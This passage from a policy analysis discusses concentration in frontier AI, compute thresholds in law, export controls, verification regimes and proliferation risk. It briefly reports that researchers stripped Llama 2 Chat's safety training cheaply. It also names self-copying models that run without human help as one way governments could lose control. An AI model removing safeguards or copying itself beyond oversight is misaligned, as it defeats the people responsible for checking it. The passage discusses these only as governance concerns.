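| Speeds up 1.5-fold | 12 | 8 months |
| Keeps its old pace | 16 | 16 months |

A lack of compute is the obvious thing that could hold a follower back. An AI system that does research needs chips to run on and more chips for its experiments. The speedup from extra chips is uncertain, but suppose that every tenfold increase in research compute doubles the pace of research. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI, which would have made its research only 36 percent faster. Its research would have been eight times as fast as that of a developer with a thousandth of its compute. On this assumption, automated research would widen the gap between the leading group and everyone else much more than the gaps within the group.

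One objection is that AI is still poor at parts of research. Models learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but a computer can't check the choice of a research direction. Kinniment and colleagues found that the length of tasks models can complete, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, but its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

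In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the systems can do. If they are right, a lab that leaps ahead internally can't immediately turn its lead into revenue or power, because its customers need time to reorganise their work. Competitors can use that time to catch up.

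This is a better answer to forecasts of sudden economic dominance than to the argument about research. An AI lab can use its own models without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise, and much of its work, such as making training cheaper, has results that a computer can measure. The models' weakness at choosing research directions matters less if a few good human researchers can choose for thousands of AI assistants. So automated research could plausibly sustain a lead if compute remains the scarce input and the discoveries don't leak.

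### Whether secret methods can stay secret

A lab can keep a discovery to itself only if others don't hear about it and can't afford to make it themselves. Leading labs are trying to keep their discoveries secret, as Anthropic's redactions show. Past experience suggests that they will find it much harder to stop others from making the same discoveries.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in two prominent open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, he added up the compute used in all the experiments reported in the publication that introduced it. He also recorded how fast the hardware was, because some ideas need many chips for only a short time.

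Many of the experiments were small. The inventors of the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. An H100 performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could do the same work in 28 hours, for about $83 at $3 an hour. Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical work. But one of these, ZeRO, required hardware about 600 times as fast as the Transformer team's.

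Barnett then considered how many of the improvements researchers could have made under strict limits on compute. About half would have been possible under a cap on total operations set at the amount used to train GPT-2, and about half under a hardware cap of eight H100s. He was studying whether governments could slow progress by restricting compute, and concluded that caps alone probably would not slow it dramatically. The result also suggests that a company would have trouble keeping its methods to itself, since outsiders with modest hardware could have found many of the important ones.

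The totals cover only experiments that the inventors reported. Unreported failures would add to the cost, but even a hundred attempts on the scale of the Transformer experiments would cost only about $8,300 today. Finding researchers who know what to try would be much harder than paying for the chips.

Discovery is getting more expensive, however. Among improvements that needed significant computation, the number of operations required grew 2.53-fold a year, while the number a dollar bought grew only about 1.3-fold, so the cost nearly doubled annually. If the trends continue to 2028, the typical improvement of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP, or about a month on 1,000 H100s, which costs $2.1 million at the same rent. A university might just manage that and a mid-sized company certainly could, but a hundred attempts at that scale would cost $210 million.

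Barnett's count also treats every improvement as equally important, although Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the measured gain to a few methods that work better at larger scale. The Transformer shows that even such a method can be invented with little compute, though proving that it works at full size takes more. The catalogue leaves out post-training and methods that closed labs kept secret, so its coverage is weakest for the methods a leading lab would now most want to protect.

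Keeping the models themselves secret is easier, and it prevents followers from distilling them, but a lab can't sell access to a model it keeps secret. A company that depends on sales to pay for its next data centre can't hold back its best model for long, although it can delay a release by some months and use the model to automate its own research in the meantime. This combination of secrecy and automation is more worrying than either alone, because the follower in the table's last row may be as capable as the leader was a year ago and still be unable to catch up without the leader's unreleased model.

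### Contracts that protect and endanger the leaders

Money can also sustain a lead. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a loop in which compute leads to better models, which attract customers, whose payments finance more compute. Firms with enough money can also reserve scarce capacity years ahead, so a newcomer finds the chips taken even if it could afford them.

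For the loop to continue, the extra money customers pay for a better model has to cover its extra cost, and sales have to keep up with the contracts. Anthropic, for example, disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing of November 2, 2026 (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate, the commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue. If revenue grew by 10 percent every quarter, they would equal about four and a half years of it, and Anthropic also has to pay salaries and other costs.

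The danger depends on when the payments fall due and whether Anthropic can cancel any of them. For example, a company might expect $120 million in revenue and sign a binding contract for $100 million of compute, which stops its rivals from renting those chips. If only $90 million comes in, the company loses $10 million, whereas a competitor that rents by the month can return some of its chips. But short-term contracts are expensive too. Anthropic mainly blamed them for its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which followed a profit in the second.

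The whole industry has made a similar bet. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites J.P. Morgan analysts who expected $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years and thought the industry would need $650 billion in annual revenue to justify it. Consultants at Bain put the necessary revenue at $2 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $17 billion in 2025, and by August 2026 their combined annualised revenue was $105 billion. J.P. Morgan's figure now looks reachable if growth continues, though Bain's is still about 19 times the two companies' August figure.

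Suppliers and customers in this industry also own parts of each other. A chipmaker or cloud company may invest in an AI developer, which then spends the money on the investor's products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition regulator, examined such deals in a staff report of January 2025. According to the summary in Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, paying for equity with cloud services ties promising developers to firms that they might otherwise displace, and makes it harder for independent labs and new cloud companies to compete. Ramzanali warns that, because of these ties, a problem at one company could also quickly reach all the others.

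### Who would survive a crash

Stock-market swings in November 2026 led people in Washington as well as Silicon Valley to consider the possibility of an AI crash, according to Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026). Wheeler (2026) warns in the Brookings Institution article *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash could increase concentration rather than end it. Dominant firms could absorb their weakened rivals, as happened with the railroads, unless regulators act first.

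Spending on American railroads peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5 percent of the country's economic output, according to Fortune (2026). After the panic of 1873 the industry consolidated, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar finds similar consolidation after the collapse of electricity companies in the 1930s and telecommunications companies around 2001. In each case, though, society kept useful assets that lasted for decades. Railroad owners charged by weight and distance, so farmers kept much of what they gained from reaching new markets.

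Kshirsagar doubts that AI will leave such a legacy. He puts the useful life of an AI chip at one to three years, so a bankrupt company's two-year-old H100s would be "comparatively worthless" to a challenger. He expects only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta to have enough cash to keep replacing their hardware. Railroads could hardly compete with farmers, but cloud companies can see which of their customers' products are succeeding and then compete with those products.

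Kshirsagar is probably right that old chips can't compete with new ones, but he goes too far in calling them worthless. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres drew about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, which costs about 11 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if a crash cut the rent of an H100 from $3 an hour to 30 cents, the rent would still cover the electricity. A crash would be an excellent time to buy for someone who only wants to match last year's frontier model, unless heavy use had worn the chips out. Kshirsagar himself thinks open-weight models could become the lasting asset of this boom.

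A crash would also be more likely to leave a small group of companies in the lead than to leave the same companies there. The four companies on Kshirsagar's list earn money from advertising, shops and office software. OpenAI and Anthropic, which Patel forecasts will use most of the world's computing power by 2028, have much less income from other businesses. Even the four are less safe than they were. Fortune notes that until recently investors were reassured because big technology companies were paying for much of the boom out of profits, but their capital spending may now exceed the cash from their operations.

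### High costs and interchangeable products

A company can survive as one of very few producers and still have little power over its customers. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) separates the question of how much money it takes to build a competitive model from the question of how easily customers can replace one model with another, which people often treat as one. Together, the answers give four possible markets.

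| | Competitive models are cheap to build | Competitive models are expensive to build |
|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | Generic AI: many suppliers, as with medicines after their patents expire | Brent Crude AI: a few very large producers sell nearly the same thing |
| **Models differ in ways that matter** | Specialized Frontiers: different leaders in different fields, helped by private data | Big AI: each generation needs more compute, data and capital, and a few firms earn oligopoly profits |

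Gahntz thinks only Big AI justifies the valuations of the leading labs. The Brent Crude market would have just as few labs, because newcomers still couldn't afford to enter, but an unhappy customer could quickly switch from one to another. The reply's third premise would fail in both scenarios, but a government negotiating with suppliers or a hospital renewing a contract would be much better off with Brent Crude.

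In the Specialized Frontiers market, training is cheap enough for many developers to enter, but a company with the only good collection of medical records or factory data might keep its lead in that field indefinitely. Falling hardware costs would not weaken that lead.

The evidence at the end of 2026 is mixed. Models' ratings for ordinary conversation have converged, which suggests that AI is a commodity. But by Patel's figures, Anthropic earns up to several times what it spends on compute, and sellers of a true commodity can't usually keep a margin like that. Long and difficult tasks, where models still differ greatly, may account for much of that margin. If so, parts of the market already resemble Brent Crude while others resemble Big AI.

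Gahntz also concludes that compute and chip providers win in every scenario. That seems right relative to the other companies in each market, since everyone needs hardware to run models. It is less safe as a prediction of profits, because a supplier that expanded for a boom would suffer badly in a crash. But it does mean that models could be cheap and plentiful while the hardware industry is very concentrated.

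### What competition law could change

Competition authorities could stop a dominant firm from buying its rivals in a crash, or force companies to sell their stakes in one another. *Tech Policy Press* favours forcing such sales and welcomes the FTC's reported scrutiny of Microsoft's cloud and AI practices. But antitrust enforcement is slow. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the *Yale Law & Policy Review*, points out that it works after the fact and one case at a time, that American courts have narrowed the most relevant doctrines over the past forty years, and that cases can take years. If the world's compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would multiply by about 120 during a five-year case.

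The article therefore argues for rules set in advance, like those for railroads and utilities. A non-discrimination rule would require a cloud company to serve its competitors on the same terms as its own AI division. Interoperability rules would make it easier for customers to switch suppliers. Critics often object that AI changes too quickly for such rules, but the article argues that the structure of the supply chain is fairly stable even though the products are not. It also argues that open models are unlikely to solve the problem, because their users still depend on the same few chip and cloud companies.

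Ramzanali would go further and separate AI models from data centres, as the Glass–Steagall Act separated American commercial banks from investment banks in 1933. Google could then no longer favour its own lab when it allocates chips. Anthropic and OpenAI would be less affected, since they already rent most of their hardware. Every developer would have to rent, but a frontier training run would cost as much as before.

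In Gahntz's terms, most of these measures make suppliers more interchangeable but do not lower the capital barrier. They would considerably weaken the financial routes to a permanent lead but do little about the route through automated research, because competition law generally allows a company to win by making a better product, even one invented by AI. Gahntz still considers interoperability, lower switching costs and public purchasing that supports alternatives worth pursuing in all or most of his scenarios.

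### How far public compute would go

Governments could lower the capital barrier by providing compute themselves. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, gives two examples of shared, publicly funded computing capacity: the National AI Research Resource in the United States and Europe's EuroHPC programme. He compares them to the irrigation systems and fisheries that the economist Elinor Ostrom studied. While one researcher is using a chip, nobody else can, so the users need rules about who belongs, what each may take and how to settle disputes. Ostrom showed that communities can often run shared resources well without a private owner or a central regulator, although good rules can only divide the existing chips fairly, not add to the supply.

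The public machines are also small. The table compares three European supercomputers with the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. All three use Nvidia's GH200, which counts as roughly one H100.

| Public supercomputer | AI chips | Share of OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany (EuroHPC) | About 24,000 | 1.4% |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 0.6% |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 0.3% |

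Scientists also need these machines for climate models, physics and much else. At $38 billion per gigawatt, building data centres as large as OpenAI's were at the end of 2025 would cost about $72 billion. But OpenAI had roughly quadrupled its compute in each of the two previous years, so a government that spent the money would probably be well behind again before it finished building.

Ramzanali suggests turning data centres that fail in a crash into a public cloud, which would be a cheaper way to get large facilities. By OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, a one-gigawatt site would hold about 900,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 40 times as many as JUPITER. The chips would age, as Kshirsagar warns, but the building and its power connection would last much longer. The plan depends on a crash that may not come, and on a government willing to spend money on AI just after investors have lost a great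 deal on it.

Existing programmes look much more useful if they aren't meant to match the leader. A tenth of JUPITER, running for 100 days at the rate assumed above for an H100, could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than Epoch AI estimates it took to train Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The whole machine could run the typical experiment that Barnett projects for 2028 in a little over a day. Well-staffed public research groups could therefore rediscover and publish many methods that companies keep secret, at least while experiments need so little computation. They could also check companies' claims, which Marciniak considers essential, since a university that relies on a company's cloud credits is badly placed to investigate that company.

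## Rules that depend on concentrated hardware

Competition law and public supercomputers can change who builds AI, but a safety rule has to identify the developers it applies to. Since 2023, legislators in Europe and the United States have mostly done this by counting the operations used to train a model. The method is precise and fairly easy to apply, but it depends on dangerous models continuing to need a lot of compute. There is good reason to doubt that they will, because the compute needed to reach any given capability is falling.

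### Why regulators count compute

Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Large clusters are detectable, and by one estimate only about 140 data centres in the class that trained GPT-4 existed in 2023. Compute is excludable, since whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and quantifiable, since a regulator can count chips and multiply by their speed. Its supply chain is concentrated, so a government can track new chips from a few factories.

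Algorithms have almost none of these advantages. The American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Talent is no easier to govern, since nobody can measure it well and free societies rightly limit control over what people study and think.

Regulators could instead wait until somebody uses a model harmfully, as they do with most products. Sastry's group doubts that this would be enough for the most severe risks. A copy of a model runs on a few chips, so nobody could find every copy, and even a few people using one copy could do disproportionate harm. A model might also be dangerous inside the company that made it, before its release.

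Rules about large clusters also don't affect most computing. The group estimates that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips produced in 2022, and less than one in 400,000 of all chips.

### The thresholds in law

The European Union has the lowest general threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in its July 2026 text, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The article doesn't mention the developer's revenue.

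California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish a short transparency report when releasing it and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models.

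New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test, which Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes as combining 10²⁶ operations with a compute cost of more than $100 million. The act also covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill but objected that its obligations were too broad and vague, and amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives January 1, 2027, as their effective date. The amended text from the New York State Senate keeps the 10²⁶ threshold, adds the $500 million revenue tier, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

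| Rule | Compute test | Other test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission can designate individual models | In force |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations | More duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Training above 10²⁶ operations | The same revenue tier; academic research exempt | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
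| American chip export controls | Performance of the chip | Where the chip is going and who will use it | Introduced in 2022, extended in 2023 |

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also uses the $500 million revenue tier. It is the first of these laws to require a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this general approach, arguing that required transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The state laws may not last, however. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care, and let the government block unsafe models.

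At $3 an hour for an H100, a training run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $210 million, and one at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $21 million. Only a large company is likely to cross California's threshold. But some very capable models fall below both. Epoch AI estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so even the EU could apply these rules to it only by designating it individually.

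The revenue tier leaves a different gap, because a start-up could raise several billion dollars and train a model far above 10²⁶ FLOP before it had many customers. It would still have to report incidents in California, but it wouldn't have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

New York's decision to drop the clause on distilled models may matter more than either gap, because a company could spend $20 million imitating a frontier model without reaching 10²⁶ FLOP. People who adapt an open-weight model also fall outside California's definition of a frontier developer, which depends on the compute the developer itself used.

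All these laws also depend on developers counting their compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check how much compute a developer reports. This is probably tolerable for a law that requires reports from companies whose data centres are visible in satellite images, but it would be much less tolerable for a law that banned something companies badly wanted to do.

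### Controls on chip exports

Export controls work earlier, by keeping chips from certain buyers altogether. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and again in October 2023. The controls define the restricted chips by their performance and also cover chipmaking equipment. They can't guarantee the conditions they depend on, which are that sellers know who will finally use a chip, that nobody diverts it through a third country, and that the buyer can't rent the same capacity or combine many weaker chips.

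Even perfect controls would mostly just delay the developers they restrict. Suppose a developer is limited to a seventh of its rival's compute and never gets another chip. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and the developer learns the new methods, it can match its rival's present model after about 1.8 years (ln 7 ÷ ln 3). The value of that delay depends on what the rival does with the time. Sastry and colleagues warn that, in the longer run, the controls give China a stronger reason to build a supply chain without American involvement, over which the United States would have no leverage.

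### How quickly a threshold wears out

A training threshold has the same problem, because better methods let developers build equally capable models below it. If efficiency improves by a factor of a every year, the time until a capability that now takes C₀ operations takes only C₁ is

t = ln(C₀ ÷ C₁) ÷ ln a

With a threefold efficiency gain each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁵ in about 2.1 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3). It would then be exempt from California's law, even though it would be just as capable as the models that led the state to pass the law.

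The same formula shows when a very small cluster would be enough. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Sixteen of them, which fit in two ordinary servers, running for a year at 40 percent of that speed perform

16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

This is one five-hundredth of 10²⁶, so at a threefold yearly gain the two servers would be enough after ln 500 ÷ ln 3, or about 5.7 years. The dates depend heavily on the rate. The table counts from the end of 2026 and includes the slowest and fastest estimates of efficiency gains discussed earlier.

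| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Years until sixteen H100s are enough | Year the sixteen H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 5.1 | 13.8 | 2040 |
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 9.0 | End of 2035 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 5.7 | 2032 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2029 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2028 |

A builder with a fixed budget has a shorter wait, because chips improve too. If the money needed for those sixteen chips buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, the wait in the middle row falls from 5.7 years to 4.3.

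These dates could be too early or too late. Frontier models of 2026 already use some of the methods behind past gains, so a 500-fold saving may not come at the historical rate. A year is also a long time to wait for one training run, and a single mistake could waste it. But a builder who starts from a published model needs far less than the full amount on any of these dates.

### One number for two jobs

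Legislators have to adjust a compute threshold to keep it useful, but the direction depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability has to fall as efficiency improves, while one meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise, because the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year.

| Years from now | Threshold for a fixed capability (falls 3-fold a year) | Threshold for the frontier (rises 5-fold a year) |
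|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.25 × 10²⁸ |

After three years the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 3,000, and no compromise between them would do either job well.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions so that they cover models and developers "at the frontier". This approach leaves out models from smaller companies and from companies behind the frontier. The legislature found that such models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

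The EU's position is less clear. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Better algorithms would justify lowering the threshold if the aim is to catch a fixed level of risk, but cheaper hardware lets more companies reach 10²⁵ FLOP, which creates pressure to raise it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites researchers who recommend raising it to 10²⁶.

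If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP will cost about $4 million in five years instead of $21 million. An unchanged threshold would then cover many modest companies with unremarkable models, while missing some models as capable as those it covers today. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year, but a review can't determine which purpose the threshold should serve.

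### What governments would need to restrain AI

A badly placed threshold in the transparency laws would at worst lead to a missing report. A government that wanted to stop AI development would have much less room for error. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett asks whether governments would still be able to stop it if they came to think the risks unacceptable. He doesn't assume that they should stop it now.

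Barnett builds on an international agreement that Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. Under it, countries would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute. They would move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, check that nobody there was doing prohibited training, and track new chips so that only those data centres received them. They would also restrict research that undermined the threshold, such as work on more efficient training or on training across many small sites. Each country would let others verify that it was complying. People could keep using existing models, which would limit the economic cost.

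The agreement focuses on training because controlling use is much harder. Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if, with or without modification, it could cause a catastrophe or substantially help to develop another model that could. Once such a model exists, governments would have to monitor every cluster able to run it, which may include clusters of only a few chips.

He describes fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to impose this regime and sorts them into four groups.

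| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of hardware | – | Existing chips spread too widely; chip production spreads | Monitoring proves unreliable |
| Thresholds stop working | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need less training compute | Training across many sites; limits on research fail | – |
| Dangerous models exist | Somebody trains one, releases one, or releases one that can run and copy itself without human help | – | – |
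| Politics | – | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries | AI companies lobby against restraint; countries refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |

The pathways also make each other worse. For example, better algorithms do more damage if many chips are already missing from the records, because they let each missing chip contribute to a more capable model.

Most of the reversible obstacles are political. For example, a government can change its mind about inspections after a frightening incident. A more efficient training method is permanent because researchers can't be made to forget it. A dangerous model is nearly as permanent, since training involves many copies on many chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even a developer who had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival country.

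### The case for acting early

Barnett bases his conclusion on this permanence and on ignorance about timing. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do. He therefore recommends that governments prepare now by finding existing stocks of chips, keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, paying for research into monitoring, and requiring developers to report what their models can do. He also wants talks between the United States and China, and cites the START treaties, under which two powers that deeply distrusted each other accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites.

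This is essentially an argument for insurance. Someone who thinks governments will probably never need to halt AI development can still accept it, as long as the preparations take few resources and losing the option would be very harmful. The claim about permanence is convincing, but the other claims are more open to dispute.

Some of the preparations cost little, such as learning where the chips are, which would also help governments combat smuggling and collect tax. But Barnett also suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from cloud companies instead. Five hyperscalers already own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, and this policy would raise their share and make smaller developers rely on them for computing power. Sastry and colleagues warn that control over compute can entrench powerful companies and authoritarian governments. That would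 also be hard to reverse, so caution is a reason against more control as well as for it.

AI may also be more advanced than Barnett's plan assumes. He would let people use existing models freely because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous, but his definition of catastrophic danger includes models that substantially help to develop dangerous successors. METR's tentative finding that AI accounts for most of a doubling in the pace of improvement at Anthropic suggests that the best models of late 2026 are at least close to meeting that definition. If they already meet it, his regime would have to monitor the use of AI from the start and would lose its least burdensome feature, the free use of existing models.

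The time needed to develop verification technology is another reason to start early, if one wants the option at all. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that countries could probably verify many agreements soon, but mostly by sending inspectors into each other's data centres. Less intrusive methods need years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assesses twenty mechanisms and finds that treaties would depend most on the least mature ones. It cites an estimate that chips that reliably record their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. The total is 5.5 to 8 years, whereas in the middle row of the threshold table, two servers could train a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today after 5.7 years.

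### What stronger controls would cost

Governments could respond to better algorithms by lowering the threshold. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, governments would have to lower it from 10²⁶ to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP within three years. A training run of that size costs about $8 million today and might cost $3 million by then, so the rule would cover start-ups and well-funded university groups. After 5.7 years, the threshold would be 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and a run of that size might cost around $60,000.

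How much this matters depends on what the rules require above the threshold. A university department could probably manage a short transparency report, but not the independent audits or the risk-management plan that large companies produce, and a ban would end the work. New York exempts its universities. This is sensible while universities are far behind the frontier, but a dangerous model would be just as dangerous if a university built it.

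A lower threshold also makes verification more demanding. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which a data centre records what its chips did and shows that too few unexplained hours remain for a prohibited run. A data centre with 5,000 H100s has 43.8 million chip-hours in a year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need 6.9 million of them, so the operator must account for at least 84 percent of its hours. If the threshold falls to 10²⁴, it must account for more than 98 percent. If ten such sites could secretly share one run, each could leave only about a tenth as many hours unexplained.

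Scher and Thiergart think an agreement might have to cover even fairly small data centres, because a country that wanted to cheat would presumably avoid the large ones. Owners other than the five hyperscalers held nearly 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for more than 350,000 clusters of sixteen. Most of that hardware is in much larger clusters, but covering small ones could still add a lot of inspection work.

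Privacy suffers as thresholds fall. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and a regulator can learn a good deal from these records without seeing anybody's data. Today's thresholds cover only large companies. Lower ones would reach the smaller clusters of hospitals, engineering firms and laboratories, whose records may reveal patients' details or unpublished work. Sastry and colleagues worry that any central store of such information would attract thieves and spies. They hope for technology that would let a regulator check whether a computation complied with the rules without learning anything else, but nobody has shown that this can withstand a determined government. They advise excluding small-scale computing from control, which is hard to reconcile with a regime whose thresholds must keep falling.

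Limits on research would be the most drastic remedy, and Barnett thinks some would be necessary if restraint lasted longer than a few months. Governments might track leading researchers and interview them regularly. He notes that few people can currently advance the frontier, so a secret programme that recruited them might attract notice. But about half of the training improvements in his earlier catalogue needed no more than eight H100s, so an inspector couldn't identify this research by its hardware. The same discoveries make AI cheaper for hospitals and climate scientists. And if AI systems take over the research, interviewing human researchers will accomplish little.

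Each of these remedies would make compute governance last longer by extending it to more people, though its original appeal was that it affected very few.

### What a frontier threshold can still do

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept that a fixed threshold fails and still want one that rises with the compute used in the largest training runs. Sastry and colleagues argue that as long as more compute gives better models, a few developers will usually reach new capabilities first. Regulators who watch those developers can learn about a new danger before anyone else can reproduce it.

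The amount of warning depends on how far behind the followers are. Moonshot took about five months to publish a model that matched a leading closed one at hacking. If a regulator had learned of the closed model's abilities on the day it was released, software companies and network owners would have had about five months to prepare. A rule that covers models before release, such as California's requirement that the largest developers report quarterly on internal use, could add a few months. That is enough time to fix many known flaws, but probably not to develop and distribute a new vaccine.

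This is a good argument for requiring information from frontier developers, and it supports the California approach fairly well. It is a weaker argument for relying on thresholds to prevent anything, because a threshold that rises fivefold a year stops covering last year's frontier models just when many more builders become able to make them.

It also misses dangers that don't require much compute, such as those from specialised biological tools like AlphaFold. The American executive order of October 2023 addressed this by setting a lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences, 10²³ operations instead of 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Researchers have also removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

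Sastry and colleagues expect more and more dangerous capabilities to become available on hardware that nobody can govern. They suggest using the large machines that governments can still oversee to develop defences before that happens.

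## How to govern AI when many can build it

Defences take time to build, and once a dangerous capability has spread, governments can no longer prevent its misuse by watching only the companies that had it first. Suppose that in 2031 thousands of organisations can train a model that would guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Rules against misuse would then have to reach all of them, in every country.

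The arithmetic also gets worse as the number of holders grows. If each of n holders has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year, whether through malice, carelessness or theft, and these probabilities are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance is 0.5 percent with five holders, 9.5 percent with a hundred and 63 percent with a thousand. For a thousand holders to have the same 0.5 percent chance as five, each would have to be 200 times as safe.

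Developers can't recall a model once they have published it. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, calls this kind of spread irreversible. Safeguards also vary between developers. For example, the French company Mistral released some models without safeguards so that users could test and refine their own (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024). Even if most countries required safeguards, some probably wouldn't.

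Governments can respond by trying to stop the worst capabilities from spreading, or by preparing society to live with them.

### The case for preventing the spread

The best-known argument for prevention comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls through luck rather than care.

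Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass would have been enough to set off a nuclear explosion. In that case, Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them the secret. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but the students it shut out would have wondered why, and some would have worked out the reason. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but not all of them. Sooner or later people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

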